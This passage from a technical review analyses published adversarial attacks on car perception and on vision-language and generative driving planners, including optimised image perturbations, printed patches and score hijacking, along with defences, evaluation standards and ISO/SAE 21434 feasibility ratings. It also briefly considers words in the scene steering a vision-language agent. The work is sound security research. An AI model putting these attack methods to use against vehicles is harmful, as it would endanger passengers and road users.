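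All the tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with the car starting about 50 metres from the sign. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested whether their patches transferred to other models. The reproduced patches worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the gap.

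Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, but the team tested one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember where a sign was

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Object tracking normally keeps a lost object for less than three seconds. These cars appear to store the type and position of a sign until they have passed it.

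This makes it harder to hide a sign, because the car needs to recognise it only once. It makes it easier to fake one, for the same reason. Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign during its approach, and the attack works at each with probability x. Then:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides the sign in 3% of approaches but fakes a sign in 97%. A test that only averages over camera frames would give a success rate of 50% for both attacks.

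The researchers applied a more detailed version of these formulas to measurements with printed patches and publicly available detectors. This version divides the approach into six distance ranges and averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack | Frames with the sign hidden, white-box | Estimated success with memory, white-box | Frames with the sign hidden, transfer | Estimated success with memory, transfer |
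|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average is misleading because an attack's success can depend on distance. With white-box access to the detector, RP₂ hid the sign in almost every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. A car with memory would recognise the sign at close range, just in time to react.

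The relevant attack for a forced stop makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. The SIB paper includes a version of this attack, and memory helps the attacker in this case. The estimated success rate is 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% when the pattern has to transfer to other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a real sign.

The formulas probably exaggerate the difference, because they treat each chance as independent. A patch that fools a detector at one moment is likely to fool it again a moment later, when the image has hardly changed. This would make hiding a sign easier than the formulas predict and faking one harder. Memory also can't fully explain the car-park results, because one of the four cars did not remember signs at all, and all six patches still failed on it.

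The low speed may also have lowered the success rate. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If the car had one chance per second to store the sign, a patch that blocks each chance 90% of the time would succeed in about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 62% at the higher one. A slow approach would instead help an attacker who uses a false sign.

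Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars. They also judged success by the sign shown to the driver, not by whether the car braked, so their two successful patches are still component-level results. The phantom tests are more direct evidence for a forced stop. Memory may partly explain why such a brief image is enough, because a car that stores a false stop sign after detecting it once could keep reacting to it after the billboard returns to the advertisement.

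## Attacks on vision-language and generative driving models

Wan and colleagues traced permanent stops to hand-written rules, such as a fixed safety margin around parked objects. Many newer driving agents leave such decisions to a learned model, which may describe the scene in words and name a manoeuvre, or score possible paths and take the best one. To change what such a car does, an attacker has to alter the model's text or its ranking of paths instead of a steering value.

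Altered camera images can cause both forced stops and lane departures. In most of the experiments, though, the attacker had to edit the images digitally inside the car, and the strongest results required access to the weights of at least part of the target model. Two of the four main studies ran no closed-loop test.

### How these agents choose a manoeuvre

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Its vision encoder converts each camera image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with an instruction such as "How should the vehicle move next?" *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks two kinds of agent built this way. The first answers in words, such as "Keep going straight", which other software turns into wheel speeds. The second uses an adapter to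 convert the language model's output into waypoints, much like those of older agents.

A generative planner starts with a set of candidate trajectories. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four such planners. DiffusionDrive takes a small set of typical trajectories, refines them in two steps and scores the results. The other three, all versions of GTRS, score fixed lists of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 trajectories. All four return the highest-scoring trajectory without checking afterwards whether it leads off the road or into another car.

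The two larger GTRS versions include safety scores, such as collision risk. But neural networks estimate these scores from the same camera features that the rest of the model uses, so an altered image can change them too.

### Changing steering and speed together

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks an older kind of agent, whose network outputs steering and acceleration directly. The paper went online in April 2026 but had appeared in a journal in 2024, and two of its three target networks, CILRS and CILR, date from 2019.

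The attacker has white-box access to the driving network and adds one faint pattern to every image of a recording. For each control i, the loss is:

$$L_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i\,\big(m_i(x+\tau)-m_i(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is a recorded image, τ is the pattern, m_i is the network's output for that control, and d_i is +1 or −1, depending on which way the attacker wants to push the output. With β = 2, the loss is 0.5 if the output does not change, 0.18 if it moves two units in the attacker's chosen direction and 1.36 if it moves two units in the opposite direction.

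The attack adds the steering and acceleration losses and adjusts their weights as it runs, so that the easier target does not dominate. In a recording of a car stopping behind a black car, equal weights changed CILRS's steering by 9.6° and its speed by 23.9 km/h. Adaptive weights almost doubled the steering change, to 18.6°, with nearly the same speed change, 23.8 km/h. The speed figures are converted from the network's acceleration output, since no car moved.

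| Network | Mean steering change | Mean speed change |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

The baseline is the network's own output for the unaltered image, so both changes are zero without an attack. The attack on MotionTransformer, the only network tested on real-world video, added a steering error not much larger than the network's usual one. Without an attack, the network's mean squared steering error on its validation images corresponds to about 2.6°.

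All the tests pushed the networks towards "right" and "faster", so they targeted sideways movement but not forced stops. In six of the seven simulated recordings, the car was stopping for a pedestrian, a red light or another car, and the attack was meant to make it drive on. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether a car would have left its lane. The attacker had the complete recording in advance and optimised the pattern on the same 15 to 66 images used to test it.

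### Hijacking a planner's scores

Changing a generative planner's output is less gradual. A small change in the scores has no effect until another candidate takes first place, and then the whole trajectory changes at once. This jump has no useful gradient, so Bouzidi and colleagues replace the chosen trajectory with a weighted average while they prepare the attack:

$$\hat{\tau}=\sum_v w_v\,\tau^{(v)}, \qquad w_v=\frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\beta \ell_u}}$$

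τ^(v) is candidate v, ℓ_v is its score, and β controls how strongly the average favours high scores. Suppose a planner has only two candidates, one straight ahead with a score of 1.0 and one that ends 2 metres to the left with a score of 0.8. With β = 1, their weights are 55% and 45%, so the average ends 0.9 metres to the left. The planner itself still chooses the straight path. As the attack narrows the gap between the scores, the average slides further left, which tells the optimisation that it is making progress. Once the second score is higher, the planner's real choice jumps 2 metres.

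The attack, DERAIL, assumes white-box access to the planner. Its loss has three terms, which reward driving far forward without swerving, moving sideways, and making slow progress with abrupt changes of speed. The attack therefore deliberately targets both lane departures and braking, but the terms conflict. In a small test on 79 scenes, removing the braking term raised the collision rate on three of the four planners.

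In the main test, DERAIL altered only the front camera image, by at most 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale. The table shows the share of scenarios with each result, without and with the attack.

| Planner | Collision | Off the road | Uncomfortable movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% | 0.0% → 3.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% | 0.9% → 18.9% |
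| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% | 0.8% → 8.2% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% | 0.9% → 43.3% |

The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but its detailed results list that figure as an off-road rate. The highest collision rate is 50.7%.

The sideways term appears to cause the departures. Without it, DiffusionDrive's off-road rate in the small test fell from 40.5% to 3.8%. The study did not count forced stops, so it provides no comparable evidence for them. Some of the uncomfortable movements may be sudden braking, but strong acceleration would also count.

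These tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real driving data. It calculates what would happen if the car followed the planned trajectory, but it does not generate new camera images as the car moves. A real car would plan again a moment later and might correct itself, unless the attacker kept altering the images. Preparing each altered image took one to two seconds, too slow for an attack that must respond to every new frame.

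Bouzidi and colleagues also report that DERAIL succeeded 100% of the time on every planner, but this success rate is a poor measure of danger. On one recorded drive, a patch of random colours also scored 100% against GTRS-Aug without raising the collision rate, so "success" apparently includes very small drops in the driving score.

### Grey-box access to the vision backbone

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe an attack that supposedly requires only knowing that the target contains a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But their threat model also assumes that the attacker can compute gradients through the target's Transformer backbone, the large network that extracts features from the images, and can use its features and attention maps, which show how much weight the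 backbone gives to each part of an image. The attacker does not need access to the part that turns these features into a trajectory.

This is white-box access to the backbone and black-box access to the rest of the agent. It could be realistic if a developer used a public vision model without changing its weights, because an attacker could download the same model. It is harder to justify for TransFuser, one of the two targets, because its Transformer layers learn their weights during driving training. The attacker would need a copy of the agent's own network.

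The attack, AFM, uses an image generator to redraw the camera image with small changes. It searches for changes that make the backbone's features differ as much as possible from the originals, with extra weight on the lower part of the image, where the road usually is. The loss includes no steering direction or speed, so any stop or lane departure is a by-product, although Zeng and colleagues describe the result as "active hijacking".

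The researchers tested AFM in a closed loop on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (a vision-language model trained to drive). SimLingo drove ten routes in the CARLA-based benchmark Bench2Drive, and the attacker intervened every tenth frame. The researchers compared AFM with several general image attacks, including PGD (which adds pixel noise), DiffAttack (which uses a different image generator) and NCF (which changes colours).

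| Attack | Mean route completion | Off-road rate | Mean collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 6 of 10 |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 7 of 10 |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 of 10 |

AFM caused the most off-road driving, which is good evidence of system-level lane departures in the simulator. It also left the car stuck on six routes, but on some of them the car may have crashed or left the road first.

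NCF, which alters colours, caused the clearest forced stops. The car never left the start on any route. Zeng and colleagues regard such "static freezing" as a minor threat compared with a swerving car, but it is the best result in the table for an attacker who wants to immobilise a vehicle. However, a completion rate of exactly zero on all ten routes could also indicate a fault in the test, which a run with harmless colour changes would have helped to rule out.

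NCF also shows that open-loop tests can be misleading. On recorded daytime images, it had the lowest success rate of the six attacks, 32%, compared with 87% for AFM and 95% for PGD. That test counted collisions, off-road driving and large deviations from the lane as successes, but not a car that failed to move.

Speed is a practical obstacle for AFM. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to prepare on a powerful graphics card. If the simulator ran at 20 frames a second, the attacker needed a new image every half second, so the attack worked only because the simulator could be paused while each image was prepared. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering only a few critical frames or printing patterns in advance, but they did not test printed patterns.

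### Misleading a chain of decisions without access

The attacker in the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues has black-box access and cannot query the target. Their attack, CAD, uses the public model CLIP as a surrogate. CLIP converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, and an image and a sentence with similar meanings get similar lists.

The attack works backwards from a wrong action. Suppose the action is to drive on at a red light. The researchers ask another model, GPT-4o, what false prediction could lead to this decision and then what false observation could lead to the prediction. The answers might be that the junction will stay clear and that the light is green. They join these statements into a text, ŷ, and alter the image until CLIP treats it as similar to that text:

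$$L_{\text{chain}} = 1 - S\big(E_v(x+\delta),\; E_t(\hat{y})\big)$$

E_v and E_t are CLIP's image and text encoders, δ is the change to the image, and S is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors being compared point in the same direction. A coherent false story is meant to survive the model's reasoning better than a single false detail would. Two further loss terms reverse CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe and make the altered image differ in meaning from the original.

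Although the text describes a particular mistake, the researchers count any drop in the model's score or any dangerous driving as a success. They did not choose a forced stop or a lane departure as a goal.

In the closed-loop test, the vision-language agent LMDrive drove in CARLA, and the attacker intervened every 50 frames. The results are averages of three runs:

| | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
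|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 49.3 ± 0.5 | 59.3% ± 6.7 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |
| CAD | 40.0 ± 0.9 | 54.6% ± 2.1 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |

The lower driving score is fairly convincing. FGSM and PGD, two standard attacks with the same limit on pixel changes, lowered it only to 45.5 and 47.5, so noise of that size doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But the fall in route completion is smaller than the variation between runs without an attack. On one route, the car turned left off its road and hit a fence, a lane departure that was a by-product of the attack. The study does not report how many routes ended this way or how often the car stopped for no reason.

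The attack allowed each colour value to change by up to 10% of the scale, about three times as much as DERAIL did. Like the ghost objects in Sahu and colleagues' study, it requires access to the car's software or wiring.

In the open-loop tests, CAD worsened the models' answers to questions about driving scenes. The final score of Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, fell from 44.9 to 34.7. The final score of DriveLM, a second driving model, fell from 53.6 to 46.3, although the accuracy part of the score stayed at 70%. These are component-level results, because a worse answer about the weather or an object may not affect the car's movement.

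### Transfer between agents with similar vision models

Zeng and colleagues conclude that any agent with a Transformer backbone is highly vulnerable to AFM. To test this, they prepared altered images on one agent and gave them to the other:

| Images prepared on | Tested on | AFM success rate | Success when prepared on the tested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | TransFuser | 12.8% | 69–88% |
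| TransFuser | SimLingo | 46.7% | 86–87% |

The first result contradicts the claim. Most of the attack's effect disappeared when the attacker did not have the target's own backbone.

The second looks better, but all six attacks in that comparison had success rates between 45% and 51%. NCF did better with images prepared on TransFuser (45%) than with those prepared on SimLingo itself (25% to 32%). This suggests that something other than the attacks, perhaps the choice of scenes, produced many of the failures. The comparison doesn't include a result for unaltered images, which would show how many failures happen without an attack.

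These two agents also have different backbones. Both contain Transformers, but their designs and training differ. Even a similar architecture is evidently not enough for attacks to transfer fully. Zhang, Keung and colleagues came closer to a fair test with CILR and CILRS, which are almost the same network with separately trained weights. Patterns prepared on CILRS transferred only weakly to CILR. Bouzidi and colleagues likewise describe transfer within one family of planners as partial.

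Using a surrogate with the same weights as part of the target model might still help an attack, but CLIP was only slightly more effective than BLIP against Dolphins. Dolphins builds on OpenFlamingo, which uses CLIP's vision encoder, while BLIP was trained separately. CLIP was the best of the five surrogates that Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared. CAD lowered Dolphins' score to 34.67 with CLIP and 34.74 with BLIP. Two other surrogates were much less effective, at 39.9 and 41.5.

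CAD also worked on models whose internals are secret. Its largest relative effect was on GPT-4o, whose score fell from 47.6 to 33.9. GPT-4o had written the false chains and graded some of the answers, so it is not a fully independent target. Still, the result suggests that an attack aimed at an image's meaning can transfer without a known shared backbone. A direct test would use two driving agents with the same unchanged vision encoder and measure how far each leaves its lane.

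### Printed patches on small robot cars

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested printed patches against two small robot vehicles, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a model track. They put the patches on a model stop sign and on another robot used as an obstacle. Dolphins chose the manoeuvre, and a second language model, LLaMA, converted it into control commands.

The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only 2 of 18 with patches. One robot drove past the stop sign and another crashed into the obstacle. The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain because the experiment had no control patch with a random pattern. A patch that covers part of a stop sign could make the sign harder to recognise regardless of the pattern on the patch.

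The researchers photographed the sign and the obstacle on the track to prepare the patches, so the attacker needed to know the place in advance. Any run the robot did not complete counted as a failure, whether it crashed, left the track or stopped. Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave tests on commercial driving systems to future work.

Bouzidi and colleagues call some of their attacks physical, but they used software to add the patches to recorded images. The same pattern covered part of other vehicles in many scenes. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, whereas a random patch raised it to 2.2%. GTRS-DP's collision rate rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The patches rarely sent cars off the road, with off-road rates at or below about 2% for all four planners.

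### Words in the scene

Because a vision-language model can read, a sentence on a sign or billboard might influence the agent as if it were part of its instructions. The attacker would need no gradient, surrogate model or access to the car, only a printer and a guess about which words would work. The attacker could aim directly for a forced stop, since "stop" is already a manoeuvre the model can name.

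None of the four studies tested readable text in the scene. CAD hides the meaning of a sentence in pixel changes and doesn't alter the written instruction. One of the defence tests does show that words can affect how LMDrive drives. Adding safety advice to the instruction, such as to avoid collision risks, raised the driving score under attack from 40.0 to 44.5. But LMDrive is trained to follow its instruction, so words that appear only in a camera image may have much less influence.

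### Defences and their results

The most effective defence for LMDrive was a network that removes noise from the images before the agent processes them. It raised the driving score under attack from 40.0 to 47.5, recovering about 80% of the loss. It recovered about half of the lost answer quality for Dolphins, but only 6% for DriveLM. Two simpler methods, JPEG compression and a form of smoothing, made Dolphins' answers worse than the attack alone had.

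Another defence detected altered images and replaced them with the clean originals. It raised LMDrive's score to 45.3, but a real car would not have clean originals to use. The researchers did not adapt CAD to any of the defences, so an attacker who knew about the noise-removing network might do better against it.

Limiting extreme steering commands helped LMDrive very little, and it scored 41.4 with the limit in place. Most of the harmful commands were probably within the normal range. A left turn is an ordinary manoeuvre that is dangerous only where there is no road to the left, so a limit on the steering angle cannot block it. The GPS rules protected TCP from steering patches because they compared its direction with the route.

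For generative planners, Bouzidi and colleagues similarly recommend a safety filter between the scores and the car's movement. The filter would need its own information about obstacles and road edges. GTRS-Aug already has learned safety scores, yet DERAIL sent it off the road in 47.9% of scenarios. GTRS-Dense, with the same kind of scores and twice as many candidates, went off the road in only 10.5%, so the safety scores alone cannot explain why it left the road less often.

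## How the cases compare: goals, measurement and access

The seven cases have different goals, assume different access and count different things as success, so their success rates do not form a ranking.

| Case | Goal | What counts as success | Component known | What the attacker changes | Test setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patches, Wong and colleagues | Stop the car or make it leave its lane | Route not completed, or a lane infraction | Weights of the camera model | A pattern the car drives past | CARLA, closed loop | All three agents stopped; TCP and NEAT kept their lanes |
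| Camera interference, Sahu and colleagues | Disrupt driving | Lower driving score, larger lateral deviation | None | Camera images | CARLA, closed loop, one route | Blur in every frame made both agents crash and leave their lanes |
| Road patches, Sato and colleagues | Lane departure | Reaching the lane line within 2.5 seconds | Complete lane-centring system | A pattern on the road | Recorded roads, a simulator, a real car without a patch | Success in at least 97.5% of 80 recorded-road scenarios |
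| False GPS signals, Shen, Won and colleagues | Send the car off the road or into the next lane | Position error of 0.895 to 2.855 m within two minutes | None, but the car's live position | The position the GPS receiver reports | Six recorded drives, two simulator runs | Off-road error from at least 97% of starting moments |
| False LiDAR returns, Cao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues | Hard brake or blocked car | Obstacle detected a few metres ahead | Apollo's detector (Cao) or none (Sun) | Points in the LiDAR data | Recorded point clouds, a planner simulation | About 75% with 60 points (Cao), over 80% with more (Sun) |
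| Roadside objects, Wan and colleagues | Permanent stop or abandoned manoeuvre | A stop although every object is irrelevant | Planner's code to find a flaw, none to use it | Positions of ordinary objects | Planner code, a simulator | Nine flaws, seven of which can cause a permanent stop |
| Altered images for newer models, four studies | Mostly unsafe driving of any kind | Varies: changed output, crash, off-road driving, lower score | Whole network, vision backbone or none | Mostly digital camera images | Recordings, NAVSIM, CARLA | One planner's off-road rate rose from 3.5% to 60.4% |

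Two rows give a success rate of about 97%, but the figures measure different things. Sato and colleagues counted the road scenarios in which the car reached the edge of its lane before an average driver could react. Shen, Won and colleagues counted the starting times from which the position error grew large enough to take a car off the road within two minutes, with the best settings for each recording.

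### Braking, temporary stops and permanent stops

A forced stop can be a hard brake that lasts a second or two, a stop that ends when the attacker leaves, or a stop that the car cannot end on its own. A hard brake is dangerous in itself. A long stop ends the journey and may block the road, even if the car slowed too gently to endanger anyone.

Peak deceleration measures how hard the car brakes. To measure how much time it loses, researchers can compare when it passes the same point s, somewhere beyond the attack, with and without the attacker:

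$$\Delta t = t_{\text{attack}}(s) - t_{\text{normal}}(s)$$

Measuring a forced stop by deceleration or delay alone would misrepresent some attacks. Suppose a car travelling at 43 km/h, the speed in Cao and colleagues' braking test, brakes to a standstill at 8 metres per second squared and immediately accelerates again at 2. It returns to its original speed after 7.5 seconds and 45 metres, a distance it would normally cover in 3.7 seconds. The delay is less than four seconds, but braking that hard could cause a rear-end collision. If the car instead slows gently and never moves again, the deceleration is harmless but the delay is unlimited.

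It is difficult to prove in a finite test that a stop is permanent. The CARLA Leaderboard ends a route after 180 simulated seconds without any action from the agent, so its result does not distinguish a three-minute stop from a permanent one. Some agents also restart late. TransFuser makes the car creep forward after it has been stopped for 55 seconds, so a one-minute test could end just before the car moves.

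Wan and colleagues have the best evidence that a forced stop is permanent. They left Autoware stopped for half an hour and confirmed in its code that nothing would release it while the boxes stayed in place. Nobody can read such a condition from a learned model, so a long test is the only evidence available, and researchers should state how long they waited.

### Deviation thresholds, lane infractions and leaving the road

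Lane departures have a similar problem, because the studies draw the line in different places. A car whose centre is 1 metre from the middle of its lane would succeed or fail depending on the study:

| Study and goal | Required lateral deviation | Does 1 metre count? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centring, local road | 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds | Yes, if fast enough |
| Lane centring, highway | 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds | Yes, if fast enough |
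| False GPS, off the local road | 0.895 m within two minutes | Yes |
| False GPS, off the highway | 1.945 m within two minutes | No |
| False GPS, into the next local lane | 2.405 m within two minutes | No |

A deviation threshold depends on the assumed widths of the car, the lane and the shoulder. Researchers should report the deviation in metres along with these widths, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

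A lane infraction in CARLA records that the car drove outside its lane, but not how far it went or whether there was anything to hit. CARLA may also miss smaller departures, as in the run by Sahu and colleagues where the mean deviation was 1.04 metres but no driving outside the lane was recorded.

Mean lateral deviation has the opposite weakness, because a short excursion has little effect on the average over a long stretch of good driving. If a car stays 10 centimetres from the centre for 58 seconds and 2 metres from it for 2 seconds, its mean deviation is only 16 centimetres. In one run with ghost objects in every eleventh frame, Sahu and colleagues report a mean of 0.14 metres with a standard deviation of 0.24. A standard deviation larger than the mean implies that the car was usually close to the centre and occasionally much further away. The maximum deviation and the time spent beyond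 the lane line would show whether the car left its lane.

### Why route completion cannot prove a forced stop

Route completion measures how far the car got, so a low score can result from either a forced stop or a crash. With every frame blurred, Interfuser left its lane and crashed, completing 9.16% of its route.

Slow driving can also lower the completion rate, as it did for Interfuser on the same route with no attacker. A fault in the test software could produce a rate of zero, and nobody has ruled this out for the colour-changing attack on SimLingo.

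A real forced stop can lower route completion only slightly. If a car stops permanently 50 metres before the end of a 1,130-metre route, it has still completed 96% of it.

The car's speed over time is much better evidence than a percentage for the whole route, because the time and place of a stop can connect it to the attack. Wong and colleagues plotted TCP's speed frame by frame under four conditions. It fell to zero only with the corrected patch, as the car approached the patch. A complete account would also list any collisions before the stop and what was in front of the car.

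### What a sound simulation test reports

A sound test starts with unattacked runs at the same place, in the same traffic and light. NEAT got stuck 5.2 times per kilometre in the May 2022 Leaderboard results. If those failures occurred at random along the road, NEAT would get stuck on about 40% of 100-metre stretches without any patch, so a single clean run before the attack would be a weak baseline.

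A harmless-patch control matches the attacker's patch in size, position and brightness but has an unoptimised pattern. It shows whether the car reacts to the attacker's pattern or to any strange object. Wong and colleagues used such a control for TCP but report none for NEAT or Rails. Attacks without a patch need an equivalent, such as random noise of the same strength or an ordinary change of colours. The control also tests the measure of success. A patch of random colours scored 100% against GTRS-Aug, which showed that Bouzidi and colleagues' definition of success included very small changes.

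Researchers also have to repeat the runs. If an attack works in all n independent runs, the lowest true success rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 5% for one run, 37% for three, 74% for ten and 90% for thirty. Three successes out of three therefore show that an attack can work, but not that it nearly always does. Fewer runs are enough to show that the patch makes some difference. If three attacked cars stop and three unattacked ones do not, chance alone would produce that split one time in twenty. With one run of each, chance would produce the equivalent split half the time.

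These calculations assume independent runs. A simulator that starts from identical conditions may repeat the same result, so the runs should vary the car's starting position, the traffic and the light. Sato and colleagues did part of this by starting their simulated car from 18 positions.

Results for each run should include the car's speed and lateral deviation over time. The model's output over the same period is also useful, because it shows whether an attack failed at the model or, as with TCP, later in the agent.

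The main result must be measured with the agent's rules and controllers on, although switching them off is a good way to find out which part protected the car. Changes to the scene need the same care. For example, Wong and colleagues' stopping result holds for a patch that daylight does not fade.

### "White-box" access to different components

The white-box attackers in these papers have access to different parts of the driving system. Wong and colleagues' attacker has the weights of the camera model. Cao and colleagues' attacker has Apollo's LiDAR detection network and the processing around it, Bouzidi and colleagues' attacker has a complete planner, and Zeng and colleagues' attacker has only the backbone that extracts features from images. Sato and colleagues' attacker has the whole lane-centring system, including the steering calculation. The attacker who has TCP's weights but doesn't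 know its rules is not a white-box attacker by the stricter definition in the 2022 survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues.

White-box access does not always make an attacker more successful. The steering patches against TCP failed even though the attacker had exact gradients through its camera model, because a GPS rule outside that model determined the car's direction. The attacker who sent false GPS signals to Apollo knew nothing about its position filter, but succeeded by watching how the car moved.

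The white-box label also doesn't cover other kinds of access that may be harder to get. The GPS attacker must know the victim's position in real time, to within centimetres. For the printed patches, Wong and colleagues needed recordings from the target agent's own cameras, from five drives along the straight road and eight round the bend. Most of the attacks on vision-language and generative models require the attacker to change images inside the car. An attacker with that much control over the car's software might find it easier to send a false steering command.

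### Knowledge to find a flaw and knowledge to use it

Wan and colleagues needed Apollo's source code to discover that boxes beside a narrow lane make the car stop, but someone who has read about the result needs only the boxes. Likewise, Sun and colleagues had to study how detection networks respond to sparse points to develop their LiDAR attack, but a later attacker can copy a suitable pattern from a recording. That attacker still needs the laser equipment.

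Attackers can exploit a general flaw in more places than a specific one. Apollo's lane-width flaw applies to any lane narrower than 2.91 metres with objects at both edges. A printed patch, however, is optimised for one model, one camera position and one stretch of road, so a copy may be useless in the next street. Repeating the attack elsewhere requires the model's weights and new recordings.

Some attacks require detailed knowledge of the network while they are happening. Zeng and colleagues compute a new image from the backbone's gradients for every frame they alter, so an attacker needs the network itself to use their method. Finding such an attack and using it therefore require about the same access.

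A threat model that states only what the researchers knew will make some attacks look harder than they are, because repeating a published attack can take less access than developing it. For an operator with robotaxis on the road, the access needed to repeat the attack is the more urgent concern.

### How realistic white-box access is

The simplest argument for assuming white-box access is that developers may use public models. Wong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn which open-source model a car uses and download its weights. The argument is sound for OpenPilot, because people drive with it and anyone can read its code. It is weaker for the agents in the study, because Wong and colleagues know of no deployed vehicle that uses them.

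Attackers may be able to obtain software that a manufacturer keeps secret. Jing and colleagues reverse engineered a Tesla far enough to feed it images and read out the detected lanes. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined ten published attacks on car components, including keyless entry systems, control units and vehicle computers. Seven of the ten used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. In one study they cite, researchers obtained a complete firmware image in about three days. They also point out that owners have unlimited time with their own cars, and that an analyst can buy a unit of the same type on the parts market. These examples show that attackers can copy software from production hardware, but not that anyone has extracted a complete driving agent this way.

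Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider some white-box assumptions unrealistic for a remote attacker. In one published attack, for example, the attacker calculates false GPS signals from the victim's LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. They also observe that black-box versions of attacks are usually weaker.

Having the model's weights may not be enough for an attack to succeed, as the GPS rules in TCP and NEAT showed. An attacker may also not know how the car combines its sensors, and a pattern that fools the camera model can fail if LiDAR data conflict with the camera model's output. Wong and colleagues suggest research on how an agent's code and configuration could leak. Until researchers have tested attackers who know these details, a failed attack by someone who has only the weights and a successful attack on a model without its rules are both weak evidence about how safe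 the car is.

Software updates could also make stolen weights obsolete, but there is little direct evidence about how quickly. The closest is Sato and colleagues' transfer test, in which patches designed for one OpenPilot model worked on two others 63% of the time. An update protects the car only if it changes the part that the attack depends on, and other weaknesses have survived updates. The flaws that Wan and colleagues found in Apollo 5.0 were still there in 6.0, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that Apollo kept the same position-fusion software from version 2.0 to version 10.0.

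White-box access to one perception model therefore seems realistic for a car that anyone can buy, and certain for open-source software. None of the seven cases demonstrates white-box access to the complete agent in a robotaxi, which is a much stronger assumption because the operator keeps the cars and outsiders can't easily buy the same computer.

### Rating attack feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434

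Car manufacturers must make such judgements about their own products, because UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level cybersecurity risk assessment before a new vehicle type can be approved. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry one out. Analysts rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility but gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou list its example values:

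| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

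More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 points means "high" feasibility, 14 to 19 "medium", 20 to 24 "low" and 25 or more "very low". *Knowledge of the item* means inside information about the target, while *expertise* means general skill. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, and an expert also knows the algorithms, hardware, attack techniques and tools.

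The ratings below illustrate how the example values apply to two cases, the roadside boxes and the false GPS signals. They do not come from a published assessment. Each case is rated once for the researchers who discover the attack and once for someone who repeats it.

| Factor | Boxes, discovery | Boxes, repetition | GPS, discovery | GPS, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
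| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 1 | 36 | 23 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | Very low | Low |

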